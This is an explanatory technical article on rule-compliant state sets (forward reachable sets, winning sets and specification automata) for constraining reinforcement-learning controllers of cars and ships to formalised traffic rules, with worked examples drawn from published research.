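# Rule-compliant state sets for the safe control of reinforcement learning agents

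## What is a rule-compliant state set, and why would a learning agent need one?

A rule-compliant state set is a set of states of a machine, such as a car or a ship, defined by formal rules. The term covers both the states the machine can reach without breaking a rule and the states from which it can keep following the rules, and the two are easily confused. Engineers compute these sets to limit a controller whose behaviour they cannot directly prove correct. Here the controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most worked examples concern traffic rules on roads and at sea, but the methods apply to any system that can be modelled and given formal rules.

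### The agent and its model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on its surroundings in steps. The state x at each step contains whatever matters for what happens next (for a car, at least its position and speed). The agent picks an action a, such as an acceleration, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the function that maps states to actions, now usually a neural network. Training changes the policy to raise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

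The network starts with random settings, and the agent keeps trying random actions during training because it has no other way to learn how good they are. Krasowski points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such random exploration contradicts any guarantee of safety. Researchers therefore train and test these agents mainly in simulation.

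An agent can learn without any description of how its surroundings work, and many do; the term for this is model-free learning. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the guarantees of that approach as "none intrinsic". A guarantee needs a system model, which has the form

x' = f(x, a, w).

Here x' is the next state and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a modeling error, or another driver's unexpected move. The designer does not know w in advance but assumes it stays within a bounded set W. Any proof based on the model applies to the real machine only to the extent that this assumption holds.

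The rules are given as a specification, which is one or more rules written in a formal language. A trajectory, the sequence of states over time, either satisfies the specification or violates it.

### Three sets that look alike

Take a car that moves at v metres per second, d metres before a sign where a limit of 10 m/s begins. It can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Slowing from v to 10 m/s takes (v² − 10²)/(2 × 5) metres, and the car can comply only if that distance fits into d, which gives

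v² ≤ 100 + 10d.

At 20 m/s, the car needs 30 m to slow to the limit. If it has only 25 m left before the sign, it has broken no rule, since the limit does not apply yet, but it can no longer comply with the limit when it gets there. Even under full braking, it passes the sign after about 1.55 seconds at 12.2 m/s, and with gentler braking it would pass at a higher speed.

The easiest set to describe contains every state that breaks no rule now. In the example, these are all states before the sign, at any speed, and the states beyond it at 10 m/s or less. Checking whether a state belongs to the set requires only a speedometer and a map, not a model. But the set is nearly useless as a safeguard because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, some states satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation that no later action can prevent.

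A forward reachable set, by contrast, depends on the car's current state and the time horizon. It contains the states the car can reach by a given time, and its rule-compliant version keeps only those the car can reach without a violation on the way. The car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m from the sign, can hold its speed or brake. One second later it is between 7.5 m from the sign (at 15 m/s, after full braking) and 5 m from it (still at 20 m/s). None of these states breaks the rule, so a planner with a one-second horizon detects no problem. With a two-second horizon, the compliant set is empty, because every possible trajectory has crossed the sign too fast by then.

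The winning set contains the states from which some control strategy can satisfy the specification indefinitely, whatever the disturbances and the other agents in the model do. It does not depend on a particular starting point. For the car, it is the region v² ≤ 100 + 10d before the sign and v ≤ 10 beyond it. A car on the edge of this region can stay on it by braking fully, because v² and 10d both fall by 10 with every metre until the car passes the sign at exactly 10 m/s. Control theorists call a region a controlled invariant set if, as here, a suitable controller can keep the system inside it for all future time.

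Disturbances shrink the winning set. If a wet road may reduce the available braking to 4 m/s², the condition becomes v² ≤ 100 + 8d, and the car at 20 m/s needs 37.5 m instead of 30 m. The designer has to use the wet-road braking figure even when the road is dry, unless the model includes a way to distinguish wet roads from dry ones.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the version without disturbances, called the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for all time. Once a trajectory leaves the kernel, the system fails within finite time.

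The forward and winning sets overlap, but neither contains the other. A car that is 25 m from the sign and cannot reverse will never reach the state 200 m further back at 15 m/s, although that state is in the winning set. The car can reach the state 5 m from the sign at 20 m/s, which is outside the winning set. The agent needs the winning set to choose its next action. An action is acceptable if f(x, a, w) lies in the winning set for every w in W. As long as the agent takes only acceptable actions, it never ends up like the car, in a state from which it cannot guarantee compliance.

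Engineers cannot compute these sets exactly for realistic machines, so they use approximations. An outer approximation contains the whole exact set and may contain other states, while an inner approximation lies entirely within the exact set. For distances up to 30 m, the line v ≤ 10 + d/2 gives an outer approximation of the car's winning set, and v ≤ 10 + d/3 gives an inner one. At 25 m the true limit is 18.7 m/s. The outer approximation allows speeds up to 22.5 m/s, so it wrongly includes the car travelling at 20 m/s, which can no longer comply. The inner approximation stops at 18.3 m/s, which excludes a few acceptable speeds but ensures that every state it includes can still comply. An outer approximation of a forward set can show that no compliant trajectory exists, because if the approximation is empty, the exact set must be empty too.

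### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

All this takes a model and a lot of computation. An obvious alternative that needs less computation is to reduce the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, and this is still current practice. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a driving model that samples a group of candidate actions and projects each over a short horizon. For every traffic rule, a candidate scores −1 if it violates the rule, 0 if the rule is inactive and +1 if it satisfies the rule. The reward combines the average score over the active rules with a term for closeness to an expert's driving. Training then favours the candidates that do better than others in the group on these two terms, but it does not remove violating actions from the choices.

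Massiani and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, any failure penalty above a finite threshold makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever possible and perform best among the safe policies. The system must be deterministic, and there must be a bound T on the number of steps for which it can delay failure once outside the viability kernel. The threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, because discounting reduces the weight of distant penalties. With γ = 0.9, that factor is about 2.9 for a failure 10 steps away and about 194 for one 50 steps away. Designers often cannot compute the threshold because it depends on the sets they hoped to avoid computing by using penalties.

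Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration and an ill-conditioned numerical problem, and *CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients can amplify the variance of the training signal and make the agent overly conservative. *CSPO* also notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. In the car example, suppose the agent gains a reward of g for every extra metre per second and loses ρe² for exceeding the limit by e. Its total reward is then highest at an excess of g/(2ρ), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero.

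The case for relying on penalties is weaker still when violations happen by chance. *SARC* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one yields 0. The risky one yields a reward G with probability 1 − ε and a violation, with penalty M, with probability ε. The risky action has the higher expected reward unless M exceeds G(1 − ε)/ε. If G = 1, M must exceed 999 when a violation occurs once in a thousand tries, and 999,999 when it occurs once in a million. For a known ε, a large enough M makes the safe action better, so *SARC* overstates the problem when it introduces this as a case in which any finite reward function fails. But the designer has to know ε beforehand, and no single M works for every ε. Also, an agent that tries the one-in-a-million action 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never encountering the violation, in which case the penalty, however large, has no effect on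 what it learns.

These results concern the optimal policy, which trained agents only approximate. Some popular algorithms also change which policy is optimal by adding a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action. Their optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero, including actions that lead out of the viability kernel. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) showed that with such a bonus no finite penalty recovers the constrained problem exactly, though a finite penalty can approximate it as closely as desired. They also showed that when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action agrees with that of the constrained problem. An operator could therefore run only the most probable action after training, but the agent still samples other actions during training.

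A related habit is to penalise the quantity that the rule limits rather than the violation, for example by penalising the car's speed in the hope that it will settle at 10 m/s. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small problem in which this cannot work. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. The right answer lies at that level. But if one minimises cos x + c sin x instead, any c below 1 drives sin x to 1, which breaks the constraint, and any c above 1 drives sin x to zero, where cos x is largest. No value of c gives the point in between. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations, and they accept that weights suit goals that really can be traded off. Their more general objection, that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the rule yet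 can pass for routine tuning, seems to me harder to escape for traffic rules.

One can also write the rule as a training constraint that caps the expected total cost of violations. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as common in reinforcement learning but note that it replaces strict invariance with guarantees on averages or probabilities. A limit on the average still allows individual violations. Krasowski adds that both kinds of soft method are typically unsafe early in training and guarantee nothing in situations the agent hasn't experienced.

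Penalties often help in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a specialised constrained algorithm. But the gain can be modest. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) reports that, in simulated encounters between ships, agents with a collision-rule term in the reward committed 2.24 rule violations per episode, compared with 2.65 for agents without it. A state set instead limits which actions the machine executes, so its protection does not depend on how much the agent has learned and applies from the first random step of training.

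### Where the proposal comes from

Krasowski and Althoff's ship agent chose among 49 discrete actions, mostly combinations of an acceleration and a turning rate, and a verification routine identified which of them complied with the rules. If accelerations and turning rates are continuous, there are infinitely many actions, so a routine cannot check them one by one. For future work, they suggested computing rule-compliant state sets and correcting the agent's actions to safe ones, for example by action projection, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest safe one. Krasowski's dissertation includes the same idea and an alternative, in which a learned automaton would predict whether continuous actions comply.

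For the sets themselves, the ship paper refers to Irani Liu and Althoff (2023), *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*. That work starts from the states a car can reach while keeping the rules, so the result is a forward set. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*, describes the computed set as an outer approximation. Both properties suit a planner, which uses the set to narrow its search and then has to find an actual trajectory inside it, but they are much less suited to correcting single actions. For the car at 20 m/s and 25 m, such a set with a one-second horizon would still contain states, and a correction that only kept the car within the set would take it past the sign too fast. Turning the proposal into a guarantee requires an inner approximation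 of the winning set.

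## How does a written rule become a condition on states?

A speed limit converts easily into a set of states because it already refers to a position and a speed. Most traffic rules are harder to convert. § 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, generally requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no figure for the distance or the braking, and BGN, a German accident insurer, calls it rather unspecific. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes traffic rules in general as "fuzzy and not well defined".

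Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge cases despite a lack of evidence, which a very exact rule would make difficult. An automated car records the traffic around it, so it can apply an exact version.

### From the statute to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues get to that version in four steps. They first collect the legal sources, including the statute, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate the rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can still check it. Restated this way, § 4(1) requires the car to keep enough distance to avoid hitting any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if that vehicle suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore that distance.

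The third step is to define predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state. This rule needs four:

- *same lane*: the two vehicles occupy a common lane.
- *in front*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- *cut in*: the other vehicle straddles a lane boundary, overlaps the car's lane and is heading into it.
- *safe distance*: the gap is larger than v²/(2B) − vₒ²/(2Bₒ) + vt.

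In the last predicate, v and vₒ are the speeds of the car and the other vehicle, B and Bₒ are their maximum decelerations, and t is the car's reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is the distance the car covers before its brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues set B to 10 m/s², Bₒ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 s. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 m.

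Each predicate corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. "And" becomes the intersection of two sets, "or" their union, and "not" the complement of a set. *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) defines a separate set for each time step because many predicates depend on other traffic. The set for *safe distance* moves down the road with the vehicle ahead, so computing it for a future step requires predicting where that vehicle will be.

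In the fourth step, the predicates go into a formula. Slightly abbreviated, the safe-distance rule is

G( *same lane* ∧ *in front* ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] *cut-in starts* ⇒ *safe distance* ).

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". At every moment, if the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not started to cut in during the last three seconds, the car must keep the safe distance. The car must check the formula against every vehicle within sensor range.

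### Always, eventually, until

G and O are temporal operators, which connect the present step to other steps. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain the four standard ones:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always", from "globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually", from "finally"): φ holds now or at some later step.
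- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before that.

For example, ¬*in intersection* U *green light* means that the car stays out of the intersection until the light is green, and that the light eventually turns green. Some logics also have operators for the past, such as O ("once"), which means that something held at least once up to now.

Several logics use these operators. Linear temporal logic, which Esterle and colleagues used for their traffic rules, expresses only the order of events. The formula F *stopped* is true whether the car stops after a second or after an hour. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, so F[0, 3 s] *stopped* requires a stop within three seconds. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses metric temporal logic because linear temporal logic cannot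 model a duration.

Signal temporal logic has time intervals too, but its predicates compare a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, so a trajectory can be given a robustness score that measures how clearly it satisfies or violates a formula. Suppose a car under a limit of 10 m/s drives at 9, 9.5 and then 10.4 m/s. Its margins are 1, 0.5 and −0.4. The score for "always within the limit" is the smallest margin, −0.4, and the score for "eventually within the limit" is the largest, 1. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, consider the score critical when signals are noisy or models imperfect, since a small measurement error could make a violation look like a trajectory with a tiny positive score.

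### Rules with memory

If the car is 8 m behind another vehicle and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is shorter than the required 11.1 m. The car still complies with the formula if the other vehicle started to cut in two seconds ago, but violates it if the car has gradually closed the gap over the past minute. All positions and speeds are the same in both cases. No set of physical states can represent this rule, because it would have to both include and exclude the same state.

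The stop-sign rule in the intersection paper has the same property. A car may pass the stop line only after standing in front of it for at least three seconds. The car's position and speed as it crosses the line don't show whether it waited.

Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts the laws a learning agent might face into types and finds that most of them depend to some extent on sequences of states and actions. An agent could store its whole history, but the history grows with every step. Ashton also considers adding a variable to the state that records whether a forbidden sequence has occurred, but warns that many such rules would make the state space large. A specification automaton is a systematic way to construct this variable, keeping only the part of the history that still matters for the rule.

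### The automaton and the paired state

Take the formula G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b holds next". Let a be "the gap is too short" and b be "the car is braking". (In this example a is a predicate, so u will stand for the agent's action.) The only thing worth remembering from the past is whether the car owes braking at the coming step. The automaton therefore needs two states, q₀ for "nothing owed" and q₁ for "b owed". It starts in q₀ and at each step reads which predicates hold:

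| Automaton state | Predicates it reads | New automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | a false | q₀ |
| q₀ | a true | q₁ |
| q₁ | b true, a false | q₀ |
| q₁ | b true, a true | q₁ |
| q₁ | b false | none (violation) |

Suppose the gap is too short at the first two steps and long enough at the third, and the car brakes at the second and third. The automaton moves to q₁, stays there and returns to q₀. If the car had not braked at the second step, the automaton would have had no transition available, so the trajectory would have violated the rule. Engineers rarely draw these automata by hand. Irani Liu and Althoff use the same formula as a small example and generate its automaton with a program called Spot.

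We combine the physical state x and the automaton state q into a pair (x, q). An action u takes the car to x' = f(x, u, w), and the automaton moves to q' based on the predicates that hold at x', which gives the new pair (x', q'). Any next physical state is allowed from (x, q₀), but only those in which the car is braking are allowed from (x, q₁). A next state with a 20 m gap and no braking therefore complies with the rule from (x, q₀) but violates it from (x, q₁). Because compliance depends on the pair, a rule-compliant state set consists of one set of physical states for each automaton state.

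The winning set and the test for acceptable actions apply to pairs in the same way as to physical states. For example, if the brakes take two steps to respond, a car that reaches q₁ without already braking has not yet broken a rule, but its pair is outside the winning set.

The learning agent also has to observe q. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Bozkurt and colleagues note that robustness scores violate this property because they depend on the history, and they restore it by adding automaton locations and clock values to the state. A clock suits timed rules because a single number can record how long ago a cut-in started, while an automaton without clocks would need about 30 states to count three seconds in steps of 0.1 s. Their automaton supplies rewards,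 and they show that any policy earning the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1, though training may not find such a policy.

### Plans that end

A planner computes trajectories only a few seconds ahead, so they are finite. Lercher and Althoff therefore use a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. A trace is the sequence of predicates that hold at each step, and anything a formula requires "next" or "eventually" must happen within it. If a holds at the last step, G(a → X b) is false because there is no next step at which b could hold. A plan therefore satisfies the rule only if the automaton ends in q₀. A car that will stop in six seconds fails the formula F *stopped* if its planning horizon is five seconds. "Always" becomes easier to satisfy because it covers only the steps up to the end of the plan.

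Mature model checkers, which are programs that test every possible run of a system model against a formula, expect linear temporal logic and infinite traces. Irani Liu and Althoff therefore rewrite their metric formulas. First they remove the time intervals, which is possible because the plan advances in fixed steps and a duration is just a number of steps. The formula φ U[1,3] ψ requires ψ to hold after one to three steps and φ to hold until then. It becomes

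(φ ∧ Xψ) ∨ (φ ∧ Xφ ∧ XXψ) ∨ (φ ∧ Xφ ∧ XXφ ∧ XXXψ),

where ∨ means "or" and each bracket covers one possible time for ψ. Linear temporal logic has no notion of seconds, but with a fixed step length it can count. The price is length. Written out like this, the formula mentions φ or ψ nine times for an interval of three steps and 495 times for one of thirty. Irani Liu and Althoff give lower complexity as a reason for the conversion, since the memory needed for model checking can grow exponentially with the length of a metric formula but only polynomially with that of a linear one. Part of this gain is only apparent, because the linear formula is longer to begin with.

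Next they remove the operators that refer to the past. Exact methods for this can enlarge a formula enormously, so they use a less strict procedure that cancels each "previous" against a "next" and treats any remaining reference to the time before the plan as false. If this were applied literally, a planner that starts afresh every cycle would have no record that a cut-in began one second earlier, and would require the full distance at once. It would also have no record that the car had already waited at a stop line. The planner therefore has to carry the relevant memory from one cycle to the next.

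Finally, they extend each finite trace to an infinite one by adding a predicate called "dead", which is false during the plan and true forever after it. In the converted formula, this predicate marks where the real trace stops.

### Satisfying the formula and obeying the law

The required gap of 11.1 m at 108 km/h is short by German standards. According to Haufe's legal commentary *Sicherheitsabstand*, drivers must keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, or 54 m at this speed, and fines start below half of that, at 27 m. In *Annahme von Vorsatz bei Unterschreitung des erforderlichen Abstandes* (2019), the Bavarian court BayObLG held that judges can normally infer intent once the gap is down to two tenths of the half-speed distance, here 10.8 m. A car 11.2 m behind another therefore satisfies the formula, but it is far below the distance at which fines begin and only 0.4 m above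 the distance at which a court could normally infer that a human driver was tailgating on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues note that automated vehicles react faster than people, which is a sensible argument for letting them follow more closely, but a court would have to accept it.

The required gap also depends heavily on the chosen parameters. If the car can brake at only 8 m/s² instead of 10, the gap doubles to 22.4 m. If it can brake at 10 m/s² but the reaction time is one second, the gap is 32.1 m.

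Other legal terms are harder to turn into numbers. § 1(2) of the StVO, as printed in Degener's *Die Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2024), forbids hindering others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Maierhofer and colleagues cite this paragraph as one basis for their rule on traffic flow, under which a car with no slow vehicle ahead must drive less than 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the permitted or suggested speed. They suggest 132 km/h for a motorway without a limit, so a car driving at 80 km/h complies. The formula omits most of the circumstances a judge might consider.

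The formulas are looser than the law in some respects and stricter in others. The safe-distance formula requires no distance during the three seconds after a cut-in, so a car could accelerate towards the vehicle that cut in, which is hard to reconcile with § 4(1). But "always" makes a single time step below the threshold a violation, whereas Haufe reports that courts disagree on how long a shortfall has to last. The stop-sign text that Maierhofer and colleagues translate requires drivers to stop and give way without specifying a duration, while their formula requires three seconds at a standstill less than a metre from the line.

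The stop-sign formula also lets a stop at one sign satisfy the rule at the next, because its "once" has no time limit and does not refer to a particular stop line. The intersection paper assumes a single intersection per scenario, on the grounds that a real vehicle can update the scenario frequently. That works if the update clears the record of the last intersection but keeps the record of the wait at the current one. The paper also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and it does not specify which rule takes priority when two conflict.

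Whether a law applies can depend on more than the trajectory. Ashton points out that some laws apply only if the agent caused or intended a state, and in 2021 knew of no temporal logic that could express intent. The exemption after a cut-in is a rough substitute for a test of causation, since it assigns fault for the short gap based on timing.

The thresholds in a formalised rule are parameters, so a developer can change them without rewriting the formula, and the predicates are modular enough to reuse for another country's laws. Researchers have used the same approach to formalise collision rules for ships. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on more than 2,500 recorded motorway trajectories, each several seconds long. They found that 62.92% of vehicles satisfied the safe-distance rule, 77.92% the speed rule and 36.56% all the rules tested. A low rate could mean that many people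 tailgate or that the formula is wrong, and it is hard to tell which because no court has judged the recorded drivers.

High compliance rates can also mislead, because a rule of the form "if A, then B" counts as satisfied when A never occurs. Compliance with the emergency-lane rule was 100% in recordings where no emergency lane was needed. At two recorded intersections, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been considerably lower. Many of these vehicles rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line.

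The intersection paper adds hand-made scenarios for all its rules, such as one in which a car fails to give way at a junction with priority signs. These test meaning better because the right verdict is known in advance. However, the researchers who wrote the formulas also chose the scenarios, so a misreading of the law could affect both. Catching such an error depends on the lawyers' review of the rule restated in ordinary language, which no proof about state sets can replace.

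## Which states can be reached without breaking a rule?

Once the rule is written as an automaton, a program can track the car and the rule together. Starting from the car's present state, it computes every state the car could be in one time step later, discards those that break the rule, and repeats this up to a planning horizon of a few seconds. The states that remain at each step form the specification-compliant forward reachable set. Irani Liu and Althoff published a first version of this computation in 2021 and a more general one in 2023, and Lercher and Althoff made it much faster in 2024. All three versions use the same vehicle model and store sets in the same way.

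### The car as a moving point

The model reduces the car to a point that moves along a reference path, usually the centre line of a lane. Its state has four numbers: the distance s along the path, the speed v in that direction, the sideways offset from the path, and the speed at which that offset changes. During a time step of length Δt, the car keeps a constant acceleration a along the path, so that

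s' = s + vΔt + ½aΔt²

v' = v + aΔt.

The sideways motion follows the same two equations with its own acceleration. Engineers call such a system a double integrator because adding up acceleration over time gives the speed, and adding up speed over time gives the position.

The model treats the car as a point with no tyres, steering or heading, so the researchers set generous bounds on its speeds and accelerations to let it make every movement the real car can. Lercher and Althoff, for example, allow up to 11.5 m/s² along the path and 2 m/s² sideways. The point can also make movements that the real car cannot, so someone has to check separately whether the car can drive the planned trajectory. The model cannot represent rules about orientation or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), since it contains neither.

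### From one time step to the next

A program cannot list infinitely many states, so it stores them in base sets. Each base set is the product of two convex polytopes, which in two dimensions are polygons without dents. One polygon contains positions and speeds along the path, the other contains sideways positions and speeds, and any point in the first can be paired with any point in the second. With the speeds left out, each base set becomes a rectangle of positions, and these rectangles together form the drivable area.

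The first operation is propagation. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, write it for the direction along the road as

R' = A R ⊕ B[−a_max, a_max].

The matrix A moves every state in the set R ahead at its current speed, and B turns an acceleration into a change in position and speed. The operator ⊕ adds every such change to every moved state.

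The car from the first section is 25 m from the sign, travels at 20 m/s, and can hold its speed or brake at up to 5 m/s². In a one-second step, A moves the car 20 m ahead, and the permitted braking reduces that distance by up to 2.5 m and the speed by up to 5 m/s. The new set is the line segment from (17.5 m, 15 m/s) to (20 m, 20 m/s). A second step turns this segment into a parallelogram with corners at (30 m, 10 m/s), (32.5 m, 15 m/s), (37.5 m, 15 m/s) and (40 m, 20 m/s).

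All these positions are beyond the sign, so the program keeps only the states at 10 m/s or less. One corner of the set remains, although the car must have passed the sign at 12.2 m/s or more to get there. The program misses this violation because it happened between two steps, and the program checks only at the steps. With steps of 0.2 s, the set correctly becomes empty at 1.6 s, because even under full braking the car is then 0.6 m past the sign and still travelling at 12 m/s. The program could still miss an excess of up to 1 m/s at the sign, since the car can lose that much speed within one step. Lercher and Althoff consider steps of 0.2 s fine enough for their purpose, because the planner checks the finished trajectory again.

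Next, the program removes states in which the car's body would overlap an obstacle or the area outside the road. To avoid discarding a collision-free state by mistake, it replaces the car's outline with the largest circle that fits inside. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, this circle ends 1.35 m short of the front bumper, so the set can include positions in which the bumper is more than a metre inside the vehicle ahead. The program repeatedly splits any base set that partly overlaps an obstacle and drops the colliding pieces.

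The program then splits the remaining base sets along the boundaries of the predicates, so that each predicate is either true or false throughout a piece, and labels each piece with the predicates that are true there. Lane edges and speed limits split the polygons along straight lines. The boundary of the safe-distance predicate is curved, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the program enlarges the pieces slightly to keep them convex. Rules about acceleration don't require splitting the sets. For the rule against braking abruptly without a reason, Irani Liu and Althoff propagate the set with a braking limit of 2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², unless the situation justifies harder braking.

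The program stores the results in a reachability graph. Each base set is a node, and edges connect it to every base set the car can reach from it in one step.

In the 2021 version, a specification could only list conditions for given time intervals, so the program could check each step's labels separately. One test required the car to follow a vehicle for the first 1.5 s, use certain lanes for the next 2.3 s, and end up ahead of that vehicle but behind a second one. The set stayed non-empty. When the researchers instead required the car to end up ahead of both vehicles, the set became empty, so they could reject the manoeuvre before planning any trajectory. The computation was slow, taking 0.9 to 2 s for horizons of 4 to 4.5 s with a road grid of 1 m cells, and 0.3 to 0.9 s with 2 m cells.

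### Driving corridors

"Until" and "eventually" depend on the order of events, so the program has to examine paths through the graph, not only the labels at single steps. Manzinger, Pek and Althoff, in *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles*, had already used reachable sets to find driving corridors, which are sequences of connected regions, one for each time step. A corridor represents a series of decisions, such as passing a construction site on the left and then staying behind a pedestrian. Their corridors avoided collisions but did not take other traffic rules into account.

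In 2023, Irani Liu and Althoff added the rules. They group base sets that touch and have the same labels into components. A corridor is a path from component to component, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon. In a scenario with three lanes and six other vehicles, an earlier method that checked every path separately would have had to check about 250 billion paths.

The researchers avoid this by combining the component graph with the specification automaton into a product automaton, whose states are pairs of a component and a specification automaton state. It can move from one pair to the next only if the car can reach the next component and the specification automaton has a transition for that component's labels. Two paths that lead to the same pair have the same possible continuations, so the program needs to examine that pair only once, and the effort grows linearly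 with the number of components. Every run the product automaton accepts is a compliant corridor. The program scores the corridors by area, speed, progress and closeness to the reference path, and passes the best one to a planner.

To measure how much this helps, Irani Liu and Althoff simulated a car on a two-lane motorway while another vehicle was joining from an on-ramp. The German rule, as formalised, forbids a car behind a joining vehicle from changing to the right lane. A planner generated thousands of candidate trajectories, and the researchers counted how many of the drivable ones complied. They then added a requirement to reach a certain section of lane within 3 s, and a stricter version requiring the car to be there between 1 and 2.4 s.

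| Specification | No corridor | Samples drawn from the corridor | Whole trajectory inside the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining-vehicle rule | 2,232 of 3,839 (58%) | 4,031 of 4,031 (100%) | 64 of 64 |
| Rule and lane section within 3 s | 968 of 3,839 (25%) | 3,418 of 4,031 (85%) | 62 of 62 |
| Rule and lane section between 1 and 2.4 s | 18 of 3,839 (0.5%) | 1,021 of 4,031 (25%) | 62 of 62 |

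The perfect score in the last column is expected, because a trajectory that stays inside a compliant corridor at every step has a compliant sequence of labels if all the labels are exact. But the labels are not exact for curved predicates such as the safe distance, and testing 188 trajectories in one traffic scene would not show how often this affects compliance.

For the first two specifications, the planner found its first compliant trajectory sooner without a corridor, because so many of its candidates complied anyway. But for the third, its computation time without a corridor rose by almost two orders of magnitude, while its time with one hardly changed.

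The sets take less time to compute when the situation is more constrained. In a crowded street scene, the researchers raised the car's initial speed from 4.7 m/s to 14.6 m/s, where a collision was unavoidable. The mean computation time fell from 140 to 4 ms because fewer base sets remained as the speed increased. Across more than 50 randomly chosen scenarios with a 3 s horizon, three quarters of the computations finished within 250 ms.

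### Checking the rule during propagation

The 2023 method computes all the states the car can reach before it checks the rules. It therefore spends time on states that the car can reach only by breaking a rule, and it splits every base set by every predicate, even predicates that make no difference at that point. Lercher and Althoff instead check the rules during propagation. They tag each base set with the states that the specification automaton could be in, and the program uses the tag to decide which predicates to check next.

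They work through one step for a formula of the form G(a → X(b ∨ c)). We can read it as a rule about a truck ahead: whenever the car is within 20 m of the truck, at the next step it must be slower than the truck or in the left lane. As with the braking rule in the previous section, the automaton needs to remember only whether the car owes a response. It is in q₀ if the car owes nothing and in q₁ if the car was within 20 m at the last step. Suppose that the previous step left three base sets, called A, B and C:

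| Base set and tag | Where it is after propagation | Pieces the program keeps, with new tags |
|---|---|---|
| A, q₁ | entirely within 20 m | slower than the truck (q₁); in the left lane (q₁) |
| B, q₀ | partly within 20 m | within 20 m (q₁); further away (q₀) |
| C, q₀ | entirely further away | all of it (q₀) |

The program drops the states from A that are neither slower than the truck nor in the left lane, because the automaton has no transition for them. It doesn't check speed or lane for B and C, because the rule requires nothing of the car in those states. The 2023 method would split each of the three sets by all three predicates, into up to eight pieces.

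The program then merges pieces that came from the same automaton state and lead to the same next automaton state. The two pieces of A become one set, and the distant piece of B joins C, so the step starts and ends with three base sets. The merged set from A contains slow states in the right lane and fast states in the left lane. This is not a problem, because all of these states satisfied the rule in the same way.

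At the end of the horizon, the program deletes the base sets in which the car has not yet made a required response. It then goes backwards through the graph and deletes every base set that has no successor left.

Lercher and Althoff prove that this procedure never loses a compliant trajectory. Their proof follows such a trajectory step by step, starting from a current state that lies in a base set whose tag includes the right automaton state. Propagation covers everything the model can do, including the trajectory's next state. Splitting keeps that state, because the automaton has a transition for it and each cut removes only states that violate the condition. Merging can enlarge sets but never shrinks them. The next state therefore also lies in a base set with the right tag, and the same argument applies at every step to the end of the horizon. Because the trajectory complies, its last base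 set is not deleted.

For a comparison with the 2023 method, they used three constructed scenarios with short horizons:

| Scenario | Base sets, 2024 method | Base sets, 2023 method | Time, 2024 method | Time, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to a crossing vehicle | 23 | 163 | 12 ms | 185 ms |
| Motorway with an on-ramp | 29 | 187 | 11 ms | 37 ms |
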